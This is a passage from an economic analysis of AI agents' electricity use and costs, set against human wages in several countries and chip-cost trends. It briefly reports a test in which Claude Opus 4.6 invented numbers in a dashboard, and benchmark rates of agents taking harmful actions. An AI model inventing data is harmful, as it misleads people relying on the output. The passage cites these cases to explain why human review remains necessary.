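Couch had done a similar calculation in January 2026 and got 41 watt-hours for his median session, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's. Most of the difference comes from session length. Couch's median session had 24 model calls and 592,439 tokens, while Hausfather's had more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens. Both work out to 60 to 70 watt-hours per million tokens. On a typical day Couch runs two or three agents at a time for a few hours, and his median day comes to 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

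The agreement per token is weaker evidence than it would be between independent estimates, because Hausfather used Couch's factors as one of his three methods. Couch calls his figures "napkin math". He started from an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, uses 40 watt-hours for a query with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens. He divided this energy between input and output according to Anthropic's prices, so an output token counts five times as much as a new input token.

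Cho and colleagues' measurements suggest that a written token should count about 100 times as much. Splitting the same 40 watt-hours according to their ratios, and applying the result to Hausfather's mix of tokens, gives about 130 watt-hours per million tokens, compared with 63 using Couch's own factors. If the ratios hold for large models, estimates from logs may be too low by a factor of two.

Hausfather cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives 459 watt-hours for an agent session of only 100,000 tokens, more than sixty times Couch's rate per token. Tokens may be counted differently in the two estimates. For example, the calculator's 100,000 may leave out tokens the agent rereads.

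### Working backward from prices

Token prices offer another route to the electricity. A provider spends part of its revenue on running the model, and part of that spending goes on electricity:

electricity = tokens × price per token × cost share × energy share ÷ price of a kilowatt-hour

The cost share is the part of revenue that the provider spends on running the model, so a provider with a 70% margin has a cost share of 30%.

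The number of tokens needed to do a day of human work is the least certain input. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), compares the token cost of tasks such as building a financial model with the cost of human labor for the same work. Its examples imply roughly $7 to $30 of tokens for eight hours of an analyst's work, or 7 to 30 million tokens at about a dollar per million. The calculations below use 12 million, which is plausible for analysis and programming but may be too low for work that is harder to divide or check.

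The figure of a dollar per million tokens comes from the same report, in which Nishball and colleagues estimate that customers using Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for agent work paid an average of $0.99 per million in spring 2026. The list prices per million were $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. In the firm's own use of Claude Code, the model read about 300 tokens for every one it wrote, and more than 90% of the input came from the cache. At that ratio, with 90% of the input cached, the list prices average $1.03 per million, close to the estimate.

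The table follows the formula for two sets of assumptions.

| Step | High case | Middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per workday-equivalent | 12 million | 12 million |
| Price per million tokens | $1.40 | $0.99 |
| Revenue | $16.80 | $11.88 |
| Cost share | 60% | 30% |
| Cost of running the model | $10.08 | $3.56 |
| Energy share | 12% | 7% |
| Spending on electricity | $1.21 | $0.25 |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 6 cents | 8.34 cents |
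| Electricity | 20 kWh | 3 kWh |

The high case allows for some use of more expensive models. Its cost share of 60% is close to Anthropic's at the beginning of 2026, when Nishball and colleagues estimate that the company's margin on inference was 38%. Its energy share lies between Epoch AI's 7% and the 16% implied by Business Insider's figures. Its electricity price is that of cheap industrial power in Texas, and cheaper power raises the result because the same spending buys more kilowatt-hours. The middle case uses the $0.99 price and the margin of just over 70% that Nishball and colleagues estimate Anthropic had reached by May. It takes its energy share and electricity price from Epoch AI's model. The biggest difference between the two results comes from the middle case's lower cost share, which by itself halves the result.

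The low case comes from Hausfather's logs. His 170 kilowatt-hours for 3.2 billion tokens work out to 0.053 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or about 0.6 kilowatt-hours for 12 million. That is a thirtieth of the high case for the same number of tokens.

The token assumption affects all three cases equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but changing it could change all three estimates substantially. The high case would give 840 kilowatt-hours if it assumed 140 million tokens at the full $5 price of new input and kept its other assumptions. The $5 price is certainly too high for agents, which mostly reread cached text, but the 140 million tokens are more plausible because some people who work with agents already use more than that in a day.

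### Checking the cases against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 provides a check on the margin. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, or 48% of revenue, compared with 30% in the middle case. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, as the company paid for expensive short-term computing. Sacra points out that these costs cover more than answering customers' requests, so they give an upper limit on the cost of inference but don't reveal its margin. If all the spending had gone on serving customers, the middle case would be 4.8 kilowatt-hours using the second-quarter figures and 5.8 using the third-quarter figures.

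Other estimates of the margin are higher than 70%. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, puts it at 85%, which would lower the middle case to 1.5 kilowatt-hours if the token price stayed at $0.99. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a margin of 83–89% on recent Opus models, but with a higher average price of $1.20 to $1.90 per million tokens. Producing those tokens would cost $0.16 to $0.29 per million, compared with $0.30 in the middle case, which gives 1.6 to 2.9 kilowatt-hours. Production cost is a better figure to compare than margin, because a company can increase its margin by raising prices without using less electricity.

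The high case also looks unlikely given the accounts. If all of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue had come from tokens at $0.99 per million, the company would have sold about 12 quadrillion tokens. At the high case's rate of electricity use, and even at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have made up more than a fifth of Anthropic's computing spending, about three times Epoch AI's energy share. At the rate from Hausfather's logs, it would have made up only about 1%, which looks too low.

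The low case is harder to rule out than the high one, because Anthropic rents much of its computing. If it pays twice the owner's cost, electricity is only 3.5% of its rent instead of 7%, which would lower the middle case to 1.5 kilowatt-hours. Couch also found some support for a low rate. He used about 75 watt-hours per dollar of tokens. At Anthropic's revenue at the time, roughly $10 billion a year, that rate implied 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You, who made the GPT-4o estimate, thought the real figure was above 80 megawatts, but this was a minimum, and the real figure could have been several times higher.

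### A day of use and a day of work

Hausfather's average of 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day happens to equal the middle case, but the two figures measure different things. His is the electricity his agents used while he directed them, checked their results and did the rest of his job. The middle case is the electricity needed for work that would otherwise take a person a full day. Hausfather used about 57 million tokens a day, nearly five times the 12 million assumed for a workday-equivalent. That assumption fits his usage if his agents did almost five days' worth of human work each day. If they did half a day's worth, a workday-equivalent would take 6 kilowatt-hours, even at his low electricity use per token. His logs don't record how long the work would have taken without agents.

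SemiAnalysis uses far more. Nishball and colleagues report just under 5 billion tokens per employee a month, or around 240 million per working day. A few people use more than 100 billion a month, which raises the average well above what most of the staff use. Some of the tokens go to jobs that used to take junior analysts many hours. Others go to jobs the firm wouldn't have attempted before, which may be valuable but don't replace anyone's working day. If 240 million tokens produced only one workday-equivalent, it would take about 13 kilowatt-hours at the rate from Hausfather's logs and 60 at the middle case's rate.

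Failed attempts also use electricity. A firm that rejects half of its agents' work and has them start again each time uses twice as much electricity per accepted job as per attempt. Tests that measure energy per attempt therefore understate the energy needed for a finished job. The firm also pays someone to find the mistakes.

The computer that runs an agent's tools also uses electricity. Hausfather leaves out his laptop, which draws about 50 watts, because it uses little compared with the data center. Over eight hours it would use 0.4 kilowatt-hours, two thirds of the low case. But this hardly affects a comparison with human labor, since an office worker would need a computer too.

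The number of tokens in a day's work also varies by model. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 divides text into smaller pieces than its predecessor, which can raise the token count by up to 35%. Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus, but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens. Kan and colleagues conclude that buyers should compare cost per task rather than cost per token. The same applies to electricity, because a model that uses more energy per token may still use less for a day's work.

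## At what wages would the electricity bill matter?

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a workday-equivalent costs about 5 cents in the low case, 25 cents in the middle case and $1.67 in the high case. To be cheaper than the electricity alone, a person would have to work for less than that per day, and hardly any office workers earn so little. At higher wages, the electricity bill rarely changes the choice between a person and a machine, because the buyer also pays for the chips and usually for someone's time to check the result.

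### Electricity as a share of a day's pay

The table shows the three electricity bills as percentages of seven levels of pay. The last two columns do the same for the full cost, which is about 14 times the electricity bill if energy makes up 7% of the total, as in Epoch AI's model.

| Worker | Pay per day | Electricity, low ($0.05) | Electricity, middle ($0.25) | Electricity, high ($1.67) | Full cost, middle ($3.50) | Full cost, high ($23.40) |
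|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, US | $319 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7% |
| Median full-time worker, US | $246 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Customer service worker, US | $179 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2% | 13% |
| Federal minimum wage, US | $58 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 6% | 40% |
| Call-center agent, Philippines | $15 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 11% | 23% | 156% |
| Salaried man, India | $11 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 15% | 32% | 213% |
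| Male casual laborer, India | $5 | 1% | 5% | 33% | 70% | 468% |

The first two rows are a fifth of median weekly earnings for the third quarter of 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The customer service figure is an average from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and the federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, according to the Bureau. The Indian figures come from the *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026) by India's National Statistics Office, which puts men's average earnings at 24,217 rupees a month in regular jobs and 455 rupees a day in casual work. The conversions assume 25 working days a month and round exchange rates of 90 rupees and 60 Philippine pesos to the dollar.

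The Philippine figure is the least official. Payscale's *Average Call Center Agent with Customer Service Skills Hourly Pay in Philippines* (2026) gives 114.50 pesos an hour, based on the pay website's data. That is plausible next to other Philippine wages. SunStar's *DOLE reminds NCR firms to implement new wage hike* (2026) reports that the minimum wage in Metro Manila rose to 755 pesos a day, or about $13, in July 2026. BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025) reports an official national average for 2024 that works out to about $14 a working day.

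All these figures are pay alone, and employers spend more than that on each employee. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of agents on tasks from real companies, multiplies American wages by 1.3 to allow for benefits, and Beijing wages by 1.45 to allow for social insurance and bonuses. With that adjustment, the American percentages in the table would fall by nearly a quarter.

The electricity bill is tiny compared with American workers' wages. Median weekly earnings rose by $18 in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or $3.60 per workday. That raise was smaller than inflation, yet it is 14 times the daily electricity bill in the middle case and slightly more than that case's full daily cost.

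### Where a low wage still beats the machine

In the middle case, the full cost of AI labor is below the pay of every worker in the table, but in the high case it is above the pay in the last three rows. Electricity is a small part of the reason. A day of AI work that costs $23.40 includes $1.67 of electricity. Even with free electricity, the chips, buildings and everything else would cost $21.73, well above the Philippine agent's pay of $15.

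The price of electricity determines whether the machine is cheaper than a worker only when the worker's pay lies between the machine's cost without electricity and its full cost. That range is $3.25 to $3.50 a day in the middle case and $21.73 to $23.40 in the high case. Women in casual work in India earn an average of 315 rupees, or $3.50, a day, which is at the top of the middle-case range. They are an exception among the workers considered here, and few casual laborers do work that a language model could take over.

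The $23.40 estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the high case's 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity make up 7% of the cost, but in the high case, running the model cost $10.08 with electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 8.34 cents, it would cost about $10.50. That is less than the Philippine agent, roughly the same as the salaried Indian man and more than the casual laborer. Even with free electricity, the model would cost about $9, which is still more than the laborer.

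Higher electricity prices don't change this much either. In the middle case, power would have to cost $82 per kilowatt-hour for the electricity used in a day's work to match the median American worker's daily pay. In the high case, it would match the casual laborer's daily pay at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the machine's full cost would then be $27 under the 7% assumption, and only $5 of that would be for electricity.

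Buyers also pay the supplier's price, which can be far above cost. In the middle case, the 12 million tokens in a workday-equivalent sell for $11.88, while the supplier's full cost is about $3.50. At $11.88, an agent is cheaper than the Philippine call-center worker but slightly more expensive than the salaried Indian man. The agent is more expensive than he is because of the supplier's margin, since electricity is only 2% of the price.

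Suppliers might cut their prices where wages are low. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country whose firms buy AI agents from abroad. They do so whenever an agent costs less than a local worker, and the two sides bargain over the saving. If there is no tax on the purchase, the price is

price = s × cost of the human work + (1 − s) × supplier's cost

where s is the supplier's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. With a human cost of $15, a supplier's cost of $3.50 and equal bargaining weights, the price is $9.25. Doubling the price of electricity raises it by about 12 cents. If the worker's pay falls from $15 to $11, the price falls by $2, so the agent stays cheaper than the worker. Under this kind of pricing, accepting a lower wage doesn't save the job until the wage is close to the supplier's cost. A supplier that charges the same price per token everywhere can't adjust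 in this way, and low-paid workers are safer from it.

Suppliers' bargaining weight can matter more to a poorer country than the cost of running the agents. Using Brazilian accounts from before generative AI, Levy Yeyati models a case in which wages have already fallen to the lowest level people will accept. If suppliers' bargaining weight is then above about 0.15, wider use of foreign agents in local services reduces the value Brazil's economy adds, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. The threshold is higher for exporters, about 0.66, because they can offset some of the loss by selling more abroad. The actual weights are unknown, so Levy Yeyati tests a range of values.

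### Retries and review

A firm that replaces a person with an agent needs work it can accept, which costs more than one attempt. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, state the condition for automating a task. A person takes one hour to do it and earns the hourly wage. An agent uses some amount of compute, including any retries, and a person spends v hours reviewing and correcting its work for each acceptable result. The firm automates the task if

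compute cost + v × wage ≤ wage

or, put another way, if the compute costs no more than (1 − v) × wage. When each task needs 15 minutes of review, the compute has to cost less than three quarters of the hourly wage. When review takes as long as doing the work, automation doesn't pay even if compute is free, and cheaper electricity makes no difference. The condition assumes that the firm already has the necessary software and procedures. If it doesn't, the savings also have to repay the cost of setting them up.

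Suppose a professional earns $319, or about $40 an hour, for a job that takes an eight-hour day. Suppose also that half of an agent's attempts at the job are good enough, so it needs two on average, and that a colleague on the same pay spends half an hour checking each one.

| Cost | Per attempt | Per accepted job |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Rest of the token price | $11.63 | $23.26 |
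| Review | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| Total | $31.88 | $63.76 |

The firm saves about $255. Review costs 80 times as much as the electricity, so cutting each review from 30 minutes to 29 would save more than getting the electricity for free.

At the Philippine wage, the person becomes cheaper than the agent for the same job, at $15 compared with about $26. An hour of review now costs less than $2, but the tokens still cost $23.76. If the supplier sold the tokens at their full cost of $3.50 per attempt, the agent's total would fall to about $9, making it cheaper than the person. Electricity costs 50 cents at either token price.

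These assumptions give break-even wages, the daily pay at which a person and an agent cost the same. Two attempts double the compute cost, and an hour of review costs an eighth of a day's pay, so the break-even wage is twice the compute cost of one attempt, divided by seven eighths.

| Case | Electricity only, one attempt, no review | Full cost, one attempt, no review | Electricity only, two attempts, one hour of review | Full cost, two attempts, one hour of review |
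|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.05 | $0.70 | $0.11 | $1.60 |
| Middle | $0.25 | $3.50 | $0.57 | $8.00 |
| High | $1.67 | $23.40 | $3.82 | $53.50 |

Even the highest break-even wage, $53.50 a day, is below the US federal minimum of $58. Doubling the price of electricity would raise it to about $57, still just under the minimum. In the middle case, the break-even wage would rise from $8 to $8.57.

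The lower a reviewer's wage, the longer a check can take before it costs more than the electricity. At a professional's pay, 25 cents buys 23 seconds of checking, and the high case's $1.67 buys two and a half minutes. At the Philippine agent's pay, the same amounts buy 8 minutes and 53 minutes. A thorough check of a day's output could therefore cost less than the electricity in the high case if the reviewer earned as little as the person the AI replaced, but not if the firm's American staff did the checking.

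The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but an agent that fails because the job is too hard for it will probably fail again. The number of tokens is unpredictable too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use on programming tasks varied widely from problem to problem. It also varied between repeated runs of the same problem, most of all on problems that used many tokens.

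Skipping the review is risky because errors can be hard to spot. Kan and colleagues asked two models to build a dashboard for one of SemiAnalysis's data sets, using an existing dashboard as an example. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the layout perfectly but invented many of the numbers and put Nvidia chips in charts of Google's chips. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, got much more of the data right but left out the home page. The false numbers are harder to notice than the missing page, because a reader has to know the data or look it up.

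Buying a more accurate model reduces the need for review, up to a point. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) used scaling experiments and a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to study how much accuracy is worth buying for tasks that involve looking at images. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so a firm minimizing its total cost often stops earlier and keeps people for the cases the system can't settle. They estimate that firms building their own systems could profitably automate about 11% of the labor cost of such tasks, mostly by automating parts of them. That share rises sharply when many firms share one service and its development cost. The estimate applies to computer vision, but improving the accuracy of language models also brings diminishing returns.

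If compute were the main obstacle, AI should already have displaced many office workers at costs as low as those in the tables. Esposito and Zhang looked for signs of this in American data through the first quarter of 2026. Industries with more work that language models could do had lost no more jobs at existing workplaces than similar industries with less of it. That could mean AI has not yet affected payrolls, or that firms are adopting it too slowly for the effect to show.

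### What companies pay for tokens and for people

In SemiAnalysis's examples, the tokens for eight hours of analyst work cost roughly $7 to $30, or 2% to 9% of a professional's pay of $319. Nishball and colleagues describe jobs that once took tens of hours and cost thousands of dollars but now take minutes and use a few dollars of tokens.

Yet the firm's token bill has reached an annual rate of $10.95 million, about 30% of what it pays its employees. This is compatible with the earlier figure because agents also do jobs that the firm wouldn't have attempted before. If electricity makes up 2% of the price of tokens, as in the middle case, it comes to about 0.6% of employees' pay.

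SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that Uber had used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months and then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, with exceptions on request. The median American software developer earns $65.38 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about $11,300 a month. At the limit, a developer's token bill would equal 13% of that pay, and about $30 of the bill would go on electricity.

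Some individuals spend far more. Jellyfish (2026), which sells software for managing programming teams, says March 2026 was the first month in which some users spent more on tokens than a junior developer earns. *ACEM* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the cost of software built with agents, cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. That salary is now about $148,000, and a token bill of that size would include about $3,000 of electricity.

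These bills grow because people use more tokens, even as each token gets cheaper. "The unit costs are going down, but the aggregate costs are going up," the investor Charles Phillips told Semafor. A company might limit its use of agents for this reason, but a large total bill doesn't mean that a person could do the same work for less.

Tests on standard tasks make it easier to compare costs. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) ran 24 models on 690 office tasks and recorded the cost, the share of tasks completed, and the share in which the agent did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person.

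| Model | Tasks completed | Harmful actions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 35.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 18.2 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | 7.6 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 20.6 cents |

The median American worker earns 35.5 cents, Fable 5's price per task, in 42 seconds, so Fable 5 is cheaper for any task that takes a person longer than that. The Philippine call-center agent needs about 11 minutes to earn that much, and about two and a half minutes to earn 7.6 cents, Gemini 3.1 Pro's price. For a five-minute task, the agent costs 16 cents, which is less than Fable 5 but twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whether the agent or AI is cheaper for that task therefore depends on the model, while the electricity probably costs less than a cent with any of the models.

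Mistakes can cost more than tokens. Fable 5 takes a harmful action in 1.9% of tasks. If each one costs $20 to put right, that adds 38 cents to the average task, more than the 35.5 cents spent on tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 28 cents less per task but makes such mistakes one percentage point more often. Leaving aside Fable 5's higher completion rate, it is worth the extra money if each mistake costs more than about $28. A misdirected email may cost nothing or lose a client, and the firm's guess about what mistakes will cost will affect its choice of model far more than the price of electricity.

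Published costs for agents usually include only part of what a buyer would pay. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, multiplies the tokens used in each attempt by list prices from November and December 2026. Its figures leave out grading, infrastructure and any unrecorded retries.

The cost of the human work is often an estimate as well. For *AlphaEval*, a language model estimated how many hours a qualified person would need for each task, and experts then adjusted the estimates. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by the research organization METR, also used a language model to estimate how long a person would need for the work in Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. METR could check the model's estimates against only 34 known times, and it warns that the estimated time savings are probably too high.

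The choice of tasks adds another bias. People give agents jobs they expect the agents to do well, and a firm that publishes examples tends to pick its successes. SemiAnalysis is also an enthusiastic customer whose subscribers pay for research on AI. Benchmark tasks tend to have clear instructions and results that a program can check, so they need the least review. The rest of a person's day may include settling what a client wants or finding out why two departments disagree, and nobody knows how many tokens that would take.

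To see how large the bias could be, suppose agents can do the easier half of a professional's day with 6 million tokens, and the harder half would take ten times as many. The whole day then takes 66 million tokens, instead of the 12 million you would get by doubling the easier half. At the middle case's token price, those tokens cost $65, a fifth of the professional's pay. The electricity costs about $1.40, less than half a percent of that pay. At the Philippine wage, the tokens would cost more than four times as much as the person, but electricity would still be only 2% of the tokens' price.

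### Physical work

All these comparisons are for work on a computer. More than half of India's workers are in farming or construction, according to India's National Statistics Office, and a data center can't do the physical work in those jobs. So for most people who earn $5 a day, the last row of the wage table compares their pay with the cost of a different kind of work.

A robot that did their jobs would need electricity for its motors, sensors and onboard computer, plus whatever a data center used to run a model directing it. Lifting a 20-kilogram load by one meter takes about 196 joules, so a thousand such lifts take about 0.05 kilowatt-hours. A real robot uses more because it also has to move its own weight and hold its position, and its motors and battery lose some energy. As an illustration, a robot that drew an average of 500 watts would use 4 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, which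 would cost 33 cents at the industrial price. The true figure depends on the machine and the job.

The robot's hardware also has to be at the work site. Unlike a chip in a data center, it can't switch to another customer's work while it waits for the next delivery of bricks. The cost of buying and repairing it is therefore spread over fewer useful hours.

Physical work takes some energy no matter who does it. A truck needs about the same energy to haul a load whether a person or a computer drives. So the comparison with the driver's wage should include only the electricity for the computer and its sensors.

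## Will better chips and models make electricity a larger share?

Better chips and models probably won't raise electricity's share by much. A job that takes half as much electricity usually takes half as much chip time, so electricity and hardware costs fall together. Electricity's share of the full cost rises only if hardware becomes cheaper per watt it draws or electricity becomes more expensive. So far, the price of hardware per watt has fallen slowly, if at all.

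### Operations, tasks and tokens

Chips do more arithmetic per joule every year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years, with the H100 reaching 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives a range of 30–40% a year and adds that the gains are gradually slowing. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.)

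Some published gains are larger because newer chips can also work with less precise numbers. Hausfather writes in The Climate Brink that Nvidia's chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, but doubling every two years would give only about 30 times as much. Lower precision probably explains much of the difference, and it saves less energy in practice than the specifications suggest. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the GPU energy used by 86 open models on seven sets of test questions. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rated speed of an H100, cut energy use by about a quarter, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

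The energy needed for a fixed task has fallen much faster. The IEA estimates that it has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold fall for its median Gemini prompt in the year to May 2025. Better chips explain only a small part of this. The IEA cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Combined with a 40% annual improvement in chips, that gives about a fourfold gain a year. The rest has to come from changes such as fuller batches, caching and smaller models. Google's figure could also have fallen because a lighter model now handles the median prompt.

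AI models could still use much less energy. In Yang and Armour's tests, most setups used several times as much energy as another that scored at least as well. In one case, a Granite model with extended thinking used 1,307 watt-hours and scored 77.6, while a Gemma model without it used 49 watt-hours and scored 79.5. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that recent improvements in models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20.

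Meanwhile, people are giving AI longer tasks. A simple chat exchange takes around a thousand tokens, but each prompt Hausfather typed into Claude Code used an average of 2.9 million. He estimates that each of these prompts used about 600 times as much electricity as a chat prompt, a smaller increase than in tokens because most of the tokens were cached. The IEA estimates that one medium-sized open model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of GPU electricity to write a short text and about 50 watt-hours to complete an agent's task with reasoning.

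Buyers can also use the energy savings to get better answers. In Yang and Armour's tests, models used about 3.7 times as much energy on average with extended thinking turned on. In each of the three size classes, a model without extended thinking came within five points of the top score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. If a firm always uses the best available model, its electricity use per job will therefore fall more slowly than the energy needed for a fixed task, and perhaps not at all.

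### Why the share stays the same

Suppose a task uses e kilowatt-hours. As before, p is the price of a kilowatt-hour and k is all other costs per kilowatt-hour used. Then

cost per task = e × (p + k)

energy share = (e × p) ÷ (e × (p + k)) = p ÷ (p + k)

Electricity's share of the cost does not depend on the energy used per task, e, because the full cost and the electricity cost are both proportional to it. If better software cuts e tenfold, the full cost of a workday-equivalent in the middle case falls from $3.50 to 35 cents and its electricity cost falls from 25 cents to 2.5 cents, so electricity is still 7% of the total. Longer tasks raise e but do not change the share either.

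The effect of a more efficient chip depends on its price. Suppose a new chip does twice as much work per joule. If it costs the same per watt as the old one, the cost of a task halves and electricity's share stays at 7%. If it costs the same per operation, and so twice as much per watt, the task becomes only about 12% cheaper and electricity's share falls to 4%.

The effect of cheaper hardware depends on how much of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center goes to hardware. Epoch AI's totals for different equipment lifetimes imply that servers and networks cost roughly $6.5 billion a year. Buildings, land, staff and everything else apart from electricity cost about $1.4 billion. The table keeps the electricity bill at $0.59 billion.

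| Hardware cost per watt | Servers and networks | Full cost | Energy share | Energy share if buildings and other costs fall as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $6.5 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% | 7% |
| Halved | $3.25 billion | $5.2 billion | 11% | 13% |
| Cut tenfold | $0.65 billion | $2.6 billion | 22% | 43% |

Even if servers were free, electricity's share would rise only to about 30%, because the buildings, substations and staff would still cost more than twice as much as the power. If every cost except electricity fell tenfold, a workday-equivalent would cost about 58 cents, including 25 cents of electricity. Electricity would then be a large part of the cost, but AI labor would be cheaper, at 35 cents per workday-equivalent, if the energy per task fell tenfold instead.

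### Is hardware getting cheaper per watt?

The price of a chip per watt follows from two trends:

price per watt = performance per watt ÷ performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per watt is growing 40% a year, so the price of chips per watt falls about 6% a year (1.40 ÷ 1.49 = 0.94). At that rate, it would take 11 years to halve and 37 years to fall tenfold. Both trends are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for performance per dollar is 36–66% a year, so the price per watt could be rising 3% a year or falling 16%. If it fell 16% a year, it would halve in four years and fall tenfold in about 14.

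Longer records conflict on whether chip prices per watt are falling. In an older dataset, from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and performance per watt every three, which implies that the price per watt falls 9% a year. But according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. The GB300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, nearly five times the P100's maximum of 0.3. On that comparison, Nvidia's best chip costs slightly more per watt than it did in 2016. The GB300 has about 200 times the computing performance, so buyers get far more computing for their money, but almost all of that gain came from higher performance per watt.

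The apparently faster drop in Epoch AI's cost estimate, from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per megawatt, is not good evidence of a trend. The later version models newer chips and a larger site, but it also updates some of the cost inputs, so an unknown part of the difference comes from a change in hardware prices.

Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, doesn't expect the next generation to cost less per watt. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, from Wccftech, cites the Foxconn chairman's estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt for a site full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, for a total of $32 billion. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for a large data center was $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion of computing hardware. The two estimates may not count a gigawatt in the same way, but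 neither suggests a steep fall in cost.

The chairman also puts depreciation at six times the power bill, which would make electricity a seventh of the two combined. But his figure for the power bill, $1.3 billion a year, is as high as Business Insider's. With Epoch AI's much smaller figure, electricity would again be 7%.

Chip prices could fall a lot, because much of what buyers pay is profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin, but it gives an idea of how large that margin is. The GB300's price would have to fall 60% to match the TPU's performance per dollar. If everything a data center spends on servers and networks fell by the same percentage, electricity's share would rise to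 13%.

Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimate that chip foundries, memory makers and suppliers of chip-making equipment each get about 3–4% of a site's capital cost, or $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt. Mechanical and electrical systems, including generators, transformers and backup power supplies, account for nearly a third. Stronger competition for Nvidia wouldn't make any of these systems cheaper.

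A shortage of memory or chip-packaging capacity, by contrast, lowers electricity's share for as long as it lasts. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks shrank from almost four months' supply to three weeks'. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each new system needs more of it. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027. If a data center had to pay ten times Bernstein's figure for memory, its capital cost would rise by roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, though large customers may not have paid the full price increase.

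Longer chip lifetimes can raise electricity's share, but only up to a limit. In Epoch AI's model, electricity would make up 10% of the full cost if equipment lasted ten years instead of about five. If the equipment lasted forever, its owner would still need a return on the roughly $27 billion it cost. At 7% a year, that return would be $1.9 billion, more than three times the electricity bill. Electricity would then make up only 15% of the total.

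Efficiency gains also limit how long a chip stays worth running. In a competitive market, the price of a job settles near the full cost of doing it on new chips, which is about 14 times the cost of the electricity they use. An old chip is therefore worth running until it needs 14 times as much electricity per job as a new one. With efficiency improving 40% a year, that takes about eight years. This assumes the site has spare room and power, since otherwise the owner would replace old chips sooner.

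### What Altman's convergence would take

How long the cost of AI would take to get "near the cost of electricity", as Altman puts it, depends on what counts as near. Electricity would make up half of the total if other costs fell by 93%, which would take about 42 years at a decline of 6% a year, or about 15 years at 16%. For electricity to make up nine tenths of the total, other costs would have to fall to about 1/120 of their current level.

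He expects automation to do this, and it could break the trend. But only a few percent of a site's cost goes to foundries and memory makers, and robots that ran chip factories for free would directly save only part of that. The larger saving would have to come from competition among chip designers, which depends more on patents, software and access to factories than on the cost of labor. Automation might help there too, if AI made it easy to design a rival chip and rewrite customers' software for it. Construction and electrical equipment would have to become just as cheap, and these are mature industries where prices have not tended to fall quickly.

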